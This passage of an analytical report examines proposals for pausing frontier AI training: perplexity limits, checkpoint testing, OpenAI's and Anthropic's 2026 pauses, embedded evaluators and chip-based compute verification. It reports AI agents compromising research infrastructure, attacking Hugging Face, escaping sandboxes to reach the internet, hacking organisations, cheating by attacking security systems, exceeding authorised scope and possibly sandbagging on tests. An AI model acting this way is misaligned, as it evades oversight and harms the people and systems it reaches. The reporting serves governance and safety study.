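| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | New capabilities that he cannot yet name |

Pachocki thinks that AI could do for pretraining research what it has just done for mathematics, perhaps as soon as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring would not keep up. He wants companies to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before they pass it. For example, they might have to develop a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted that he set neither a first limit nor a date.

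The proposal's main attraction is that it doesn't require anyone to know what the next model will be able to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. That supports having a limit, but it also means nobody has good grounds for setting it at 0.70 rather than 0.73. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the remark at thezvi, doubts that the lower score caused the leap in mathematics, because so much else was improving at the same time.

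Pachocki acknowledges four weaknesses. First, companies train and test on different data. Second, the score doesn't correspond to any task people care about. Third, it leaves out advances after pretraining, above all step-by-step reasoning, which greatly raises ability without lowering perplexity. Fourth, even a perfect model could not predict all of a text, which sets a floor on the score, and nobody knows where that floor is. As scores approach it, smaller improvements will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. A step of 0.02 near 0.70 might then matter more than the step of 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the successive limits he hopes for could not be evenly spaced.

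Tokenizers cause a further problem, because the score is an average per token. Suppose two models each have losses that add up to 200 over the same passage of code. If one model's tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other's splits it into 300, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 0.67. The second score is already past the range where Pachocki expects new capabilities, although the second model predicts the passage no better. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any limit. Several OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for tokenizers was not hard and that the company had not made a specific proposal.

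Dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, instead of by the number of tokens, probably removes the distortion caused by different tokenizers. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested this in a statement quoted on thezvi. He also reported a score of 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores are directly comparable because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had access to OpenAI's test set.

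Differences in training data are harder to correct for. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama. Among models with the same loss on web text, those trained on RedPajama did better on a test of conversational question-answering, but among models with the same loss on code, those trained on C4 did better. OpenAI's scores come from code, so a company that trained on more code might reach a limit based on them sooner without being ahead in biology or persuasion. Pachocki concedes in a footnote that predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3. A common test set would make scores easier to compare, but two companies' models could have equal scores and still differ in how dangerous they are.

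### Replies to the proposal

Ten days later, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, assessed a simple version of the idea, in which companies would not train any model with a lower perplexity for at least the next few months. It called this version "good, but less good than other pacing proposals".

One of their worries is that companies could cheat. Under a limit of this kind, a company wants its model to score badly, which is easy to arrange. For example, a model that never produces the letter Z assigns that letter a probability of zero, so the model's perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training code and datasets, and perhaps train the model a little further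 to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Some cases would be unclear even to an honest auditor, such as a company that switches to predicting several tokens at once. Davidmanheim still thinks the measure is harder to game than most plausible alternatives.

The proposal also lets a company keep finding better training methods while it waits. This creates an overhang, a stock of unused progress that allows a sudden jump when the limit ends or when somebody steals that progress. Larsen and colleagues would add limits on research into pretraining methods. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, ranks caps on compute first and delays before deployment second. He regards any limit on a model's capabilities as a bad way to slow development, because the underlying research continues.

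Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance. Pachocki's essay doesn't provide for one. They argue that a delay is worthwhile unless the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good. They also expect that companies could amend a weak first standard once it was in place.

### Testing checkpoints

Du and colleagues, at the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, saved and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. Each of their three main runs used 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 60 to 70 checkpoints. The same number of checkpoints spread evenly over the 29-day run described earlier would mean one every 10 to 12 hours.

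Saving checkpoints therefore doesn't prevent frequent testing, and automated benchmarks (standardised sets of questions) can be run on each one. But benchmarks mostly measure general ability. To find out whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a pathogen, developers also rely on red-teaming, in which experts probe it for specific dangerous abilities. Heim and Koessler stress that a comprehensive evaluation takes a lot of effort. A regulator could realistically ask for benchmarks at every checkpoint but expert testing at only a few.

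Even a thorough test can miss an ability. A model that fails a task may succeed when the tester words the question differently, and no number of failures proves that it can't do the task. A company can choose tests it expects the model to fail. The model might also underperform on purpose, or the company might make it underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising tests as their perplexity falls, so sandbagging may be worst in the models a limit is meant to catch.

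Checkpoints are harder to evaluate than finished models. Heim and Koessler recommend fine-tuning a pretrained model before testing it, to bring out its full ability. A serious checkpoint test therefore includes some post-training, and the main run may continue in the meantime. Developers also tend to make smaller adjustments to the weights as a run nears its planned end, and Du and colleagues note that a model performs best when this schedule matches the length of its training. A checkpoint from the middle of a long run is thus weaker than a model trained on the same data in a run planned to end there. A developer who has to stop could finish training from the last checkpoint with progressively smaller adjustments and get a better model than the one tested.

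Timing is the most serious limitation for anyone who wants to act before completion. If an ability appears suddenly, as on the examinations in Du's experiments, the model is still guessing on the test before the jump, and by the next test the saved weights already contain the ability. Frequent tests can stop the developer from going much further, but only after that ability has been acquired. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) suggests one remedy for models whose abilities may still grow, a safety buffer in which protective measures begin below the level of capability that experts consider hazardous. This works well when a milder form of the ability comes first, for example when a model finds simple software flaws before it can plan an attack. It does not protect against an ability with no such precursor.

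### How far post-training raises a fixed base model

A base model, which has only been pretrained, can become much more capable without any change in its perplexity score. Davidson and colleagues tried to measure how much more capable, using other researchers' published results. They asked how much more training compute an unimproved model would need to match the improved one. If the original training took C operations and the unimproved model would need C′, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

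Toolformer, for example, was a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3 had used an estimated 20 times as much training compute. On those tests, fine-tuning was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold, and it used only about 0.1% as much compute as the original training. In another case, a second model rated 100 candidate answers to each mathematics problem and selected the best. This was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 26-fold, but each answer took about 200 times as much compute to produce.

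"AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining" surveys techniques applied to a model after its initial training. Most of them improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original run. The estimates are rough, and many apply to a narrow set of tasks. For example, training a model to follow instructions improved that skill as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in training compute would have, but brought no gain on many other language tests.

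In 2024 Heim and Koessler took these gains into account and still recommended counting only pretraining compute. They thought post-training was unlikely to let a model catch up with others that had used orders of magnitude more pretraining compute. They suggested that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower to allow for future techniques.

The record since then suggests that post-training has a larger effect than they allowed for. In OpenAI's published scores, there is little difference between the base models behind GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. Mowshowitz concludes at thezvi that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, except that GPT-4.5 was larger. A perplexity limit set slightly below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress. *Prescriptive Scaling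 Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites studies in which post-training led to large differences between models with similar training FLOP.

The flat stretch in OpenAI's scores may be partly a measurement artefact. The company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and if the new one cuts code into fewer pieces, an uncorrected graph would hide some real improvement in pretraining. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI and compute, suspects that the graph's shape comes from the way OpenAI measured it. OpenAI also admits that the test set is small. These problems probably don't account for the gains from reasoning, since Pachocki says those gains don't show up in the score.

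Pachocki's answer is that post-training mostly brings out abilities the model already gained in pretraining. His example is step-by-step reasoning, which GPT-4 did well enough to make training for it worthwhile. If he is right, a limit on pretraining eventually limits ability too, and its effect depends on how much more ability post-training can bring out of today's base models. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone could turn these models into an AI researcher better than any human, which could then probably build smarter systems without breaking the perplexity limit. In that case the limit would come too late. But pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit now would slow that progress, whereas in 2024 it would have had little effect on it.

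### What each signal can justify

| Signal | Earliest reading | Main gap | Orders it can reasonably support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned compute | Before the run | Says little about which abilities will appear | Notice, protection of weights, scheduled tests; a ban only at a very high limit |
| Log-perplexity | Forecast before the run, measured throughout | Ignores post-training; hard to compare between companies | A stop at an agreed score until safeguards improve |
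| Tested capability | At a checkpoint, ideally after some post-training | Can miss an ability, or find it only once it exists | Limits on that model's further training and use |

A combined rule could use planned compute to determine which runs to monitor, require those runs to pause at an agreed loss, and use tests at that point to determine whether they continue. Developers can usually forecast loss from a model's size, data and compute, so a company would know before training whether a run was likely to reach the agreed loss. To cover gains from post-training, the rule would also have to require new tests after each major round, even if the base model never changed.

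Before the tests, the regulator knows only that a run is unusually large or has reached a score at which earlier models gained surprising abilities. That would rarely meet the FRONTIER Act's test of imminent catastrophe, and it won't satisfy people who think the government should stop a run only on evidence of a specific danger. Larsen and colleagues don't mind that the score is far removed from any real task, because they think weak security and inadequate methods of control already justify slowing down. They think a regulator needs a stopping point that companies can measure and can't easily fake, but doesn't need to predict what abilities a model would gain if training continued.

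## Pauses that developers imposed on themselves

No law sets such a stopping point, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic halted or postponed parts of their own work several times. In most cases the company already had the weights and stopped a later stage, such as reinforcement learning or release. The exception is that Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run from November to January.

### OpenAI's summer halt

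On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it shut down the container service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. (A container is an isolated space for running a program.) The same month, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI also stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then reviewed each job before deciding whether it could resume.

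A second trigger came on 7 August, when OpenAI decided that Astra, an unreleased model, might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI told the White House it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August, while the company was still holding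 back some smaller experimental runs. Six days later OpenAI released Astra, built on its largest training run to date, which used more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Neither stop could have prevented Astra's hacking ability from emerging, since OpenAI found the evidence for it by testing a model it already had. OpenAI used the time to strengthen safeguards. It isolated its training environments more strictly and extended its automatic monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. If the monitor finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring requires additional compute equal to about 20% of the inference compute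 being monitored. This considerable ongoing use of compute is better evidence that the company changed something than the length of the halt.

OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face attack, in which a model was given very hard tasks and could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without its usual safeguards, attempted this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. But OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and it soon had reason to worry about the same kind of behaviour in Astra's successor.

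Outsiders had only OpenAI's account of the halt. The company did not say when the two weeks began or ended. In August it called the large run "planned", but in September it said it had "restarted" the run, so it is unclear whether the run had begun before the halt.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

Twenty-three days after the large run restarted, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. This pause was broader than the summer halt because it also covered internal use of finished models with access to tools.

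During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software relies on. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

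That pause is therefore over, but the public only learned this on 23 October, three weeks after it ended. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, had published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

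The September escape suggests that OpenAI had restarted too early in August, or at least that it could not yet tell when its defences were good enough. The second pause was shorter than the first, but OpenAI tested those defences harder during it. Afterwards, OpenAI claimed only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

On 28 September, with the pause still in force, OpenAI halted the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, said that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had praised Astra four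 weeks earlier for staying within its authorised scope.

A developer that shelves a release still has the base model, and can put it through more post-training and release the result under a new version number. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a review of Anthropic's share prospectus, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) was already looking ahead to a version 6.2 of Astra.

### Anthropic's pledge and its practice

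Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy tied more capable models to stronger safeguards, and other leading companies copied the idea. Anthropic once committed to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to an Axios report on OpenAI's slowing of Astra. Semafor reported that month that under the new version of the policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

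Anthropic had weakened a promise before. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, including tests for early warning signs, by the time its models reached the third level. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude 4 Opus under third-level protections without those tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that its current policy set capability thresholds for the fourth level. It revised the policy again in August 2026, according to Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors*.

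Amodei still writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He gives no test for this, and thezvi sees no explanation of how the company would discover its error and act on it. Yet Anthropic held back work several times after dropping its formal pledge, so its written policy has been a poor guide to its behaviour in both directions.

The longest of these delays was to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. According to techtrenches.dev, a critical technology blog, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had withheld it from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Like the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, this delayed a release.

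Anthropic paused part of its training in the summer. On 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, it disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, it said that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A reinforcement learning environment is a simulated setting in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards, so a company can switch off the risky ones and keep training in the rest.

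### The delay of pretraining

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said no incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*.

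Security work is best done before a training run, when there are no weights to steal, so that the model is protected from its first checkpoint. Because no run had started, Anthropic lost no computation and had no half-trained model to resume from. Six weeks is also longer than the entire 29-day run on 100,000 H100s.

Investors had heard about the delay five weeks earlier, through the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October. In it, the company disclosed that it had put off the start of pretraining for a new base model by "more than a month", as quoted by techtrenches.dev. The stated purpose was to better protect its weights and intellectual property from theft. The company also warned that such delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

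The two accounts are compatible, but reports of the prospectus give security as the reason, while Amodei's essay adds alignment. The headline's "training pause" is misleading because the prospectus describes a postponed start, and nobody switched off a run. Even techtrenches.dev, which is hostile to the company, accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk also makes the prospectus stronger evidence than the essay. But neither source reports an original start date from it, and "more than a month" is imprecise.

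Anthropic continued other work, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. But it delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and recently paused general releases of new frontier models. techtrenches.dev describes the release pause as a hold on some newer models until the company has better filters against misuse.

### The waiting period

Amodei's essay also introduced a rule that, for 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Alignment, security and safety research are exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and may lengthen the period. He wants the law to require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days.

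The rule addresses recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build a stronger one at an accelerating pace. METR, whose researchers worked inside Anthropic, estimated in November that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and about 80% of the acceleration probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI, according to techtrenches.dev.

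The period stops neither people nor older models from doing capability research. It takes away only the extra speed that the new model would have brought:

time lost = waiting period × (1 − old research speed ÷ new research speed)

Suppose each new model makes research 25% faster, so that three new models in a year roughly double its speed. While the company waits to use a new model, it works at 80% of the speed that model would allow, so it loses a fifth of the waiting period. The loss is 2.8 days under Anthropic's trial and 12 to 18 days under the proposed law. The pretraining delay is far larger than either.

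The waiting period would matter more if self-improvement became very fast. If a model could design and train its successor in a day, there could be hundreds of generations in a year. A 14-day wait between each model and the successor it helps build would limit this to 26 generations a year, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would limit it to between four and six. The rule therefore slows development little while progress depends on people and long training runs, but has more effect as self-improvement becomes faster and more dangerous.

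A longer period could also keep a company permanently a generation behind in its own research. Anthropic's releases of 22 September and 9 November were 48 days apart. If both sets of models advanced the frontier and finished training about that far apart, a 60-day wait would still bar the first set from capability research when the second was ready, while a 14-day wait would have ended weeks earlier. Anthropic said in its draft prospectus that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases was inherent to staying at the frontier, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). Business Standard interprets the gap between 14 and 60 days as a sign of that commercial pressure.

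The exemption for safety work is sensible because a new model may be the best tool for finding flaws in the company's defences or in the model itself. It is also the easiest part of the rule to abuse. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge such cases, but techtrenches.dev objects that he names nobody to check the 14 days or to record which jobs used the new model. The rule also needs to define its starting point. Unless it covers checkpoints, a company could use a late one for useful research before training officially ends.

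### The pauses as evidence

| Pause | What stopped | Length | What continued | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on models for deployment; largest such run | Two weeks; large run until 28 August | Smaller runs, other research, products | OpenAI's posts |
| OpenAI, September | Training and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | Agents' tests of its defences | OpenAI's statements; fixes not verified by METR and Redwood |
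| GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | No end date | OpenAI kept developing Astra models | Press reports and OpenAI's statement |
| Anthropic, Mythos | Release | February to June | Other releases | Amodei's post |
| Anthropic, summer | External cyber evaluations; higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Training in other environments | Anthropic's post |
| Anthropic, next model | Start of pretraining | At least six weeks | Model releases, safety work | Prospectus and Amodei's essay |

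The main criticism of these pauses is that outsiders cannot audit them. techtrenches.dev points out that no outsider saw Anthropic's original November date or will see the day pretraining starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. Readers raised the same doubt on the forum LessWrong, where StanislavKrym (2026) had posted the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One asked whether the company had finished pretraining another model and would spend the time on post-training, as it would have anyway. Another replied that a false claim this public would probably prompt a whistleblower to come forward.

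That reply is reasonable if the concern is an outright lie. It doesn't answer the first reader, because a company could call a normal gap between training runs a delay without saying anything false. To rule that out, an outsider would need to see the schedule as it stood before the decision.

Critics also point to product releases. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei first called for a slowdown, and two days into OpenAI's September pause. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* drew a similar contrast in August. Some analysts told Wang and Soni that no leading company would slow down if doing so risked giving rivals an advantage. These releases show that the industry as a whole did not stop, but they are weak evidence of whether the pretraining delay was real, because models on sale in November came from runs that were already over. The delay will affect products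 only later.

Suspicion about motives began before the November essay. In June, when Anthropic called for a conditional slowdown days after confidentially filing for its share offering, Scientific American reported that sceptics saw such announcements as business strategy. Anthropic's shares closed almost 16% higher on the day of the November essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But a major index provider was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy it, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

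*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei considers a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI likewise says its new security standards caused great cost and delays to frontier research. Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. The delay and the 14-day rule are evidence against that conclusion, although both are modest compared with what Amodei wants the law to require.

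### Embedded evaluators

The companies can best answer the charge of secrecy by letting outsiders in. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

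METR has the highest of three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. At the middle level, evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks.

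Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks Anthropic compares poorly with large banks, which get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Bank examiners also answer to the state, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. OpenAI has made a similar commitment to embedded evaluators, but thezvi thinks neither company has delivered full employee access, because both have intellectual property to hide.

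Under this arrangement, METR's November report gave the public an outside estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, with a wider range of uncertainty than a press release would have included. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Checking a delay is easier than measuring the speed of research. An evaluator with access to planning documents and cluster records could confirm that a run due in November did not start, and could publish that without revealing the model's size or design. Anthropic regards details of its compute and training as commercially sensitive, so it would have to agree not to redact the dates. Anthropic's own records might also omit a run. To rule that out, the evaluator would need records from the companies that rent computing power to Anthropic, which include Google, Amazon, Microsoft and smaller providers.

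## Detecting a training run and cutting off its chips

Cloud companies already collect much of what an evaluator would need to find a missing run. To bill their customers, they record which chips each customer uses and for how long, how the chips are connected, and how much power they draw. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring chips, verifying claims about them and enforcing rules on their use, and counts these records among the few that a regulator could rely on today. But the records don't cover chips that a developer owns, and each provider sees only its own customers.

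A developer who wanted to hide a training run would leave it out of any report, so a regulator needs evidence that the developer doesn't control. The regulator also needs a way to stop the run before it finishes.

### What outsiders can see

Training draws a lot of power steadily for weeks. Training BLOOM, an older language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or an average of 150 kilowatts. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws more than 800 times as much, before cooling. Electricity meters can therefore reveal a large cluster, and infrared images can show the heat from an undeclared site.

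Power use alone can't show what the chips are computing, because climate simulations and financial models can use power in much the same way as AI training. Ansari found no published study of how often detection based on power would raise a false alarm. Data on network traffic and processor activity are more informative, and researchers have used them to train software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. They tested it on cooperative users, and nobody has systematically measured how well it works against a developer who disguises the job. Even if the software wrongly flagged only 5% of 10,000 ordinary jobs, investigators would have 500 false alarms to work through. Correctly identifying a job as AI training also doesn't establish that it breaks a rule.

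### Snapshots and training records

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model), Shavit (2023) proposes a system that would let inspectors find out afterwards what a chip had been doing. He assumes that a developer might gain from breaking the rules but will do so only if it can still appear to comply.

The evidence of a training run would come from the chips themselves. A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds a slice of the weights. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would briefly freeze the chip and save a snapshot of that slice to the developer's own storage. The firmware would also compute a hash, a short code that in practice only that exact slice could produce. It would keep the hash on the chip, where the developer can't change it, or send it to a server that the inspectors trust. The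 timing has to be random because a developer who knew when the next snapshot was due could load harmless weights just before it. Shavit's calculations assume one snapshot per chip every ten days on average.

A hash proves only that certain weights were on the chip, so the developer must also keep a training transcript for each run, which records the settings, the data in the order they were used, and intermediate checkpoints. For every hash, the developer has to produce a transcript that leads to the matching weights. Shavit thinks a false transcript would be very hard to invent, because the settings and data almost completely determine the millions or billions of numbers in each slice of the weights.

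Inspectors still have to check that the transcript is genuine. They could do this by replaying parts of the run, since repeating all of it would cost as much as the original and probably wouldn't give exactly the same weights. Developers won't want to hand over their data and weights, so Shavit suggests doing the replay on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. Nobody has yet developed a version of this check that is both provably secure and efficient. If somebody does, inspectors could enforce more than a limit on FLOP, because a verified transcript would also show what data went into the model and how much of the training was reinforcement learning. Inspectors could also test the resulting model.

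The system also needs people to examine chips in person. Hardware experts generally accept that someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its protections, but most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are hard to hide. Inspectors would choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for tampering. A developer who didn't want inspectors in its data centre could send the chips to a neutral site.

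Random selection works only if the inspectors have a complete list to choose from. Chip-producing countries would therefore have to track every chip from the factory onwards, which is feasible because few factories make them. Chips sold before tracking begins leave a serious gap, since many lack the necessary security features and governments may be unable to find them.

### How many chips to inspect

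Suppose a secret run uses a share f of all the chips on the list. A randomly chosen chip has a probability of 1 − f of not belonging to the run, so n chips all miss it with a probability of (1 − f)^n. For a 95% chance of finding at least one chip from the run, this probability must fall to 0.05, which gives:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − f)

Inspectors need to examine about 300 chips to find a run that uses 1% of the stock, and about 3,000 to find one that uses 0.1%. The number depends on the run's share of the stock, not the stock's size, so 300 inspections would be enough to find a run on 100,000 chips out of 10 million.

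The formula assumes that every chip in the run has logged a snapshot. If chips log one every ten days on average, about 5% would have logged nothing after 30 days, and inspectors would need about 315 inspections instead of 300. After a week, half would have logged nothing, and inspectors would need about 600.

Monthly inspections might not find the 29-day run on 100,000 H100s described earlier until it was over. Examining 600 chips every week would probably reveal it after seven days, but would take about eight times the work. By then the run would have done a quarter of its 10^26 FLOP, so a snapshot would show a model well below a limit of 10^26 FLOP. Inspectors could act on it only if the law also banned unreported runs or set a lower threshold. Shavit recommends lowering the threshold if the aim is to catch a run before it finishes. His guarantee covers only runs that reach twice the limit,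 because every snapshot from the first half of such a run shows a model that was still legal.

Smaller runs are much harder to find. Shavit calculated how many inspections a year would give a 90% chance of detecting a run within 30 days of its end. With 10 million H100s in the world, this would take about 6,000 inspections a year for a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, 77,000 for one of about 10^25 FLOP, and 2.4 million for one the size of GPT-3 (3 × 10^23 FLOP). Spreading a run over more months on fewer chips barely helps the developer avoid detection, because inspectors have more opportunities to pick one of those chips.

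He also estimated the staff needed to find runs of 10^25 FLOP among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If an inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the task takes about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 active inspectors in 2021, so the number of inspectors is not the main obstacle.

A harder problem is that the same chips also do scientific computing, which the firmware cannot easily distinguish from AI training. Until someone solves this, Shavit would exempt some chips, and the system could guarantee only that no illegal run took place on the others. If inspectors find a run after it has ended, the weights already exist, and the developer may have copied them without leaving a trace. The system could deter developers who fear punishment, but it would be much less useful against one who only needs to finish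 one run.

### Several layers of verification

Shavit's system would fail if someone defeated the snapshots. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checks. A full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, so a cheating government would have to get past all of them.

| Layer | What it provides | Main weakness |
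|---|---|---|
| Security features on chips | Logs of each chip's activity | Unsolved technical problems; a state may not trust the chip's supplier |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips, to compare with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors, such as power meters | An estimate of total computation, to compare with the declared total | Estimates may be inaccurate |
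| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff who know of a violation | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Information from spies, intercepted signals and hacking | Hard for other countries to check |

These layers must confirm that the declared work is what the developer claims and that there is no undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. Satellite images can supplement the search for hidden sites, but Baker and colleagues don't consider them robust enough to be a layer.

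The sensors would make it possible to compare a site's computation with what its developer declares. If the site's power use suggests that its chips did 10^26 FLOP in a month, and the declared jobs add up to 7 × 10^25, somebody has to explain the difference. It is hard to know, however, how efficiently the chips worked. A developer that claims 40% utilisation but achieves 56% does 40% more computation than it declares, which is more than enough to hide a run. Baker and colleagues list estimating utilisation and power use among the open research problems.

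The layers that rely on people are the most readily available, since a whistleblower programme needs no new technology. Someone who has seen the plans can also report a run before it starts, which is earlier than any sensor could detect it. It is much less clear how well this would work in a country that punishes informants.

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified, but they relied on the literature and 18 expert interviews, and engineers have yet to build or attack many of the devices. The team expects that a determined state could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until research has advanced substantially. The technical layers may also not be fully independent, because the taps and sensors are both likely to need trusted clusters to analyse their data, and a flaw in those clusters could undermine both.

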